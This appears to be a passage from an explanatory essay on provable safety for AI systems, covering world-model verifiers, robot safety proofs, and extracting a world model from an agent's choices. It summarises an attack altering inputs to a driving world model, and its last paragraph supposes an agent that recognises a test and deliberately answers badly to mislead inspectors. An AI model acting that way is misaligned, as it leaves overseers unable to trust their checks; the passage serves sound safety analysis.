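Making the certificate ten times stricter barely reduces the risk, while halving the chance that the model is wrong removes more than 40% of it. The verifier can't estimate that chance because it works entirely within the model, so the estimate has to come from comparing the model with real events.

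In this example, a small trial would help a lot. Ten robots could work for a day with a net over the shaft. If the model is wrong, there is a 97% chance that at least one will fall. If none does, the chance that the model is wrong drops from 2% to about 0.06%, and the total risk drops to about 0.12% a day. A trial wouldn't reveal an error that appears only in rare conditions, such as a power cut. Without a trial, a company that puts 1,000 robots to work with the same model should expect about one fall on the first day if the model is right and about 300 if it is wrong.

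An attacker could also cause the error deliberately. Tran describes an attack in which researchers altered the inputs to a world model for driving so that it added or removed vehicles in the videos it generated. Evaluators judged up to 55% of the targeted attacks successful, although the videos still looked normal. Training driving software on the altered videos made its planning about 20% worse. A verifier that relied on a model attacked in this way could give a valid proof of a false conclusion.

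### Proofs about people

People are much harder to model than a lift shaft, but some proofs don't require predicting what they will do. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second, covering 25 cm as it brakes. If nobody nearby moves faster than 2 metres per second, a person can cover at most 1 metre in that time. A robot that starts braking whenever someone comes within 1.25 metres will therefore have stopped before they meet, whatever the person does. The proof still depends on the sensors and on the assumed top speed, and a running child could exceed 2 metres per second.

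People's responses to advice have no similar physical limit. A message that calms one claimant may lead another to abandon a valid claim, and the result may depend on things the insurer can't observe. People also change their behaviour once they know how a system works. A model might forecast average responses well enough to be useful, but that is much weaker than a guarantee for each person.

The specification is also difficult to write when the system must prevent manipulation rather than something fairly easy to define, such as a collision. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand a system optimising against it would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". Guaranteed safety therefore looks feasible for some physical machines in controlled spaces, but not for a general assistant that advises people.

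### Extracting the agent's own model

Richens and colleagues suggest that the world model these checks need could also come from the agent itself. This would help if capable agents come to operate in environments that people can't model. The theorem implies that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal how its environment works, so inspectors could in principle extract a model from the agent and use it to check its plans. The model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long-term goals, which is when oversight matters most.

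It would be least helpful for rare accidents, where the theorem's error bound is large relative to the risk. With δ = 0.1, the agent would need to handle goals with about 2,200 sub-goals before the error bound for a 0.1% risk fell to 0.1%.

The extracted model also may not show what the agent believes. The theorem recovers how the environment really behaves. To recover the agent's own view of the environment, Richens and colleagues need a different assumption, that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that view. Either model describes what actions lead to, but not which results the agent will pursue when it has no test goal.

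The method also assumes that the agent tries to succeed at every test goal. If the agent recognised the test and deliberately chose badly, the extracted model could be wrong. Inspectors could guard against this by including transitions whose probabilities they already know, but an agent might answer those correctly and still mislead them about the others.
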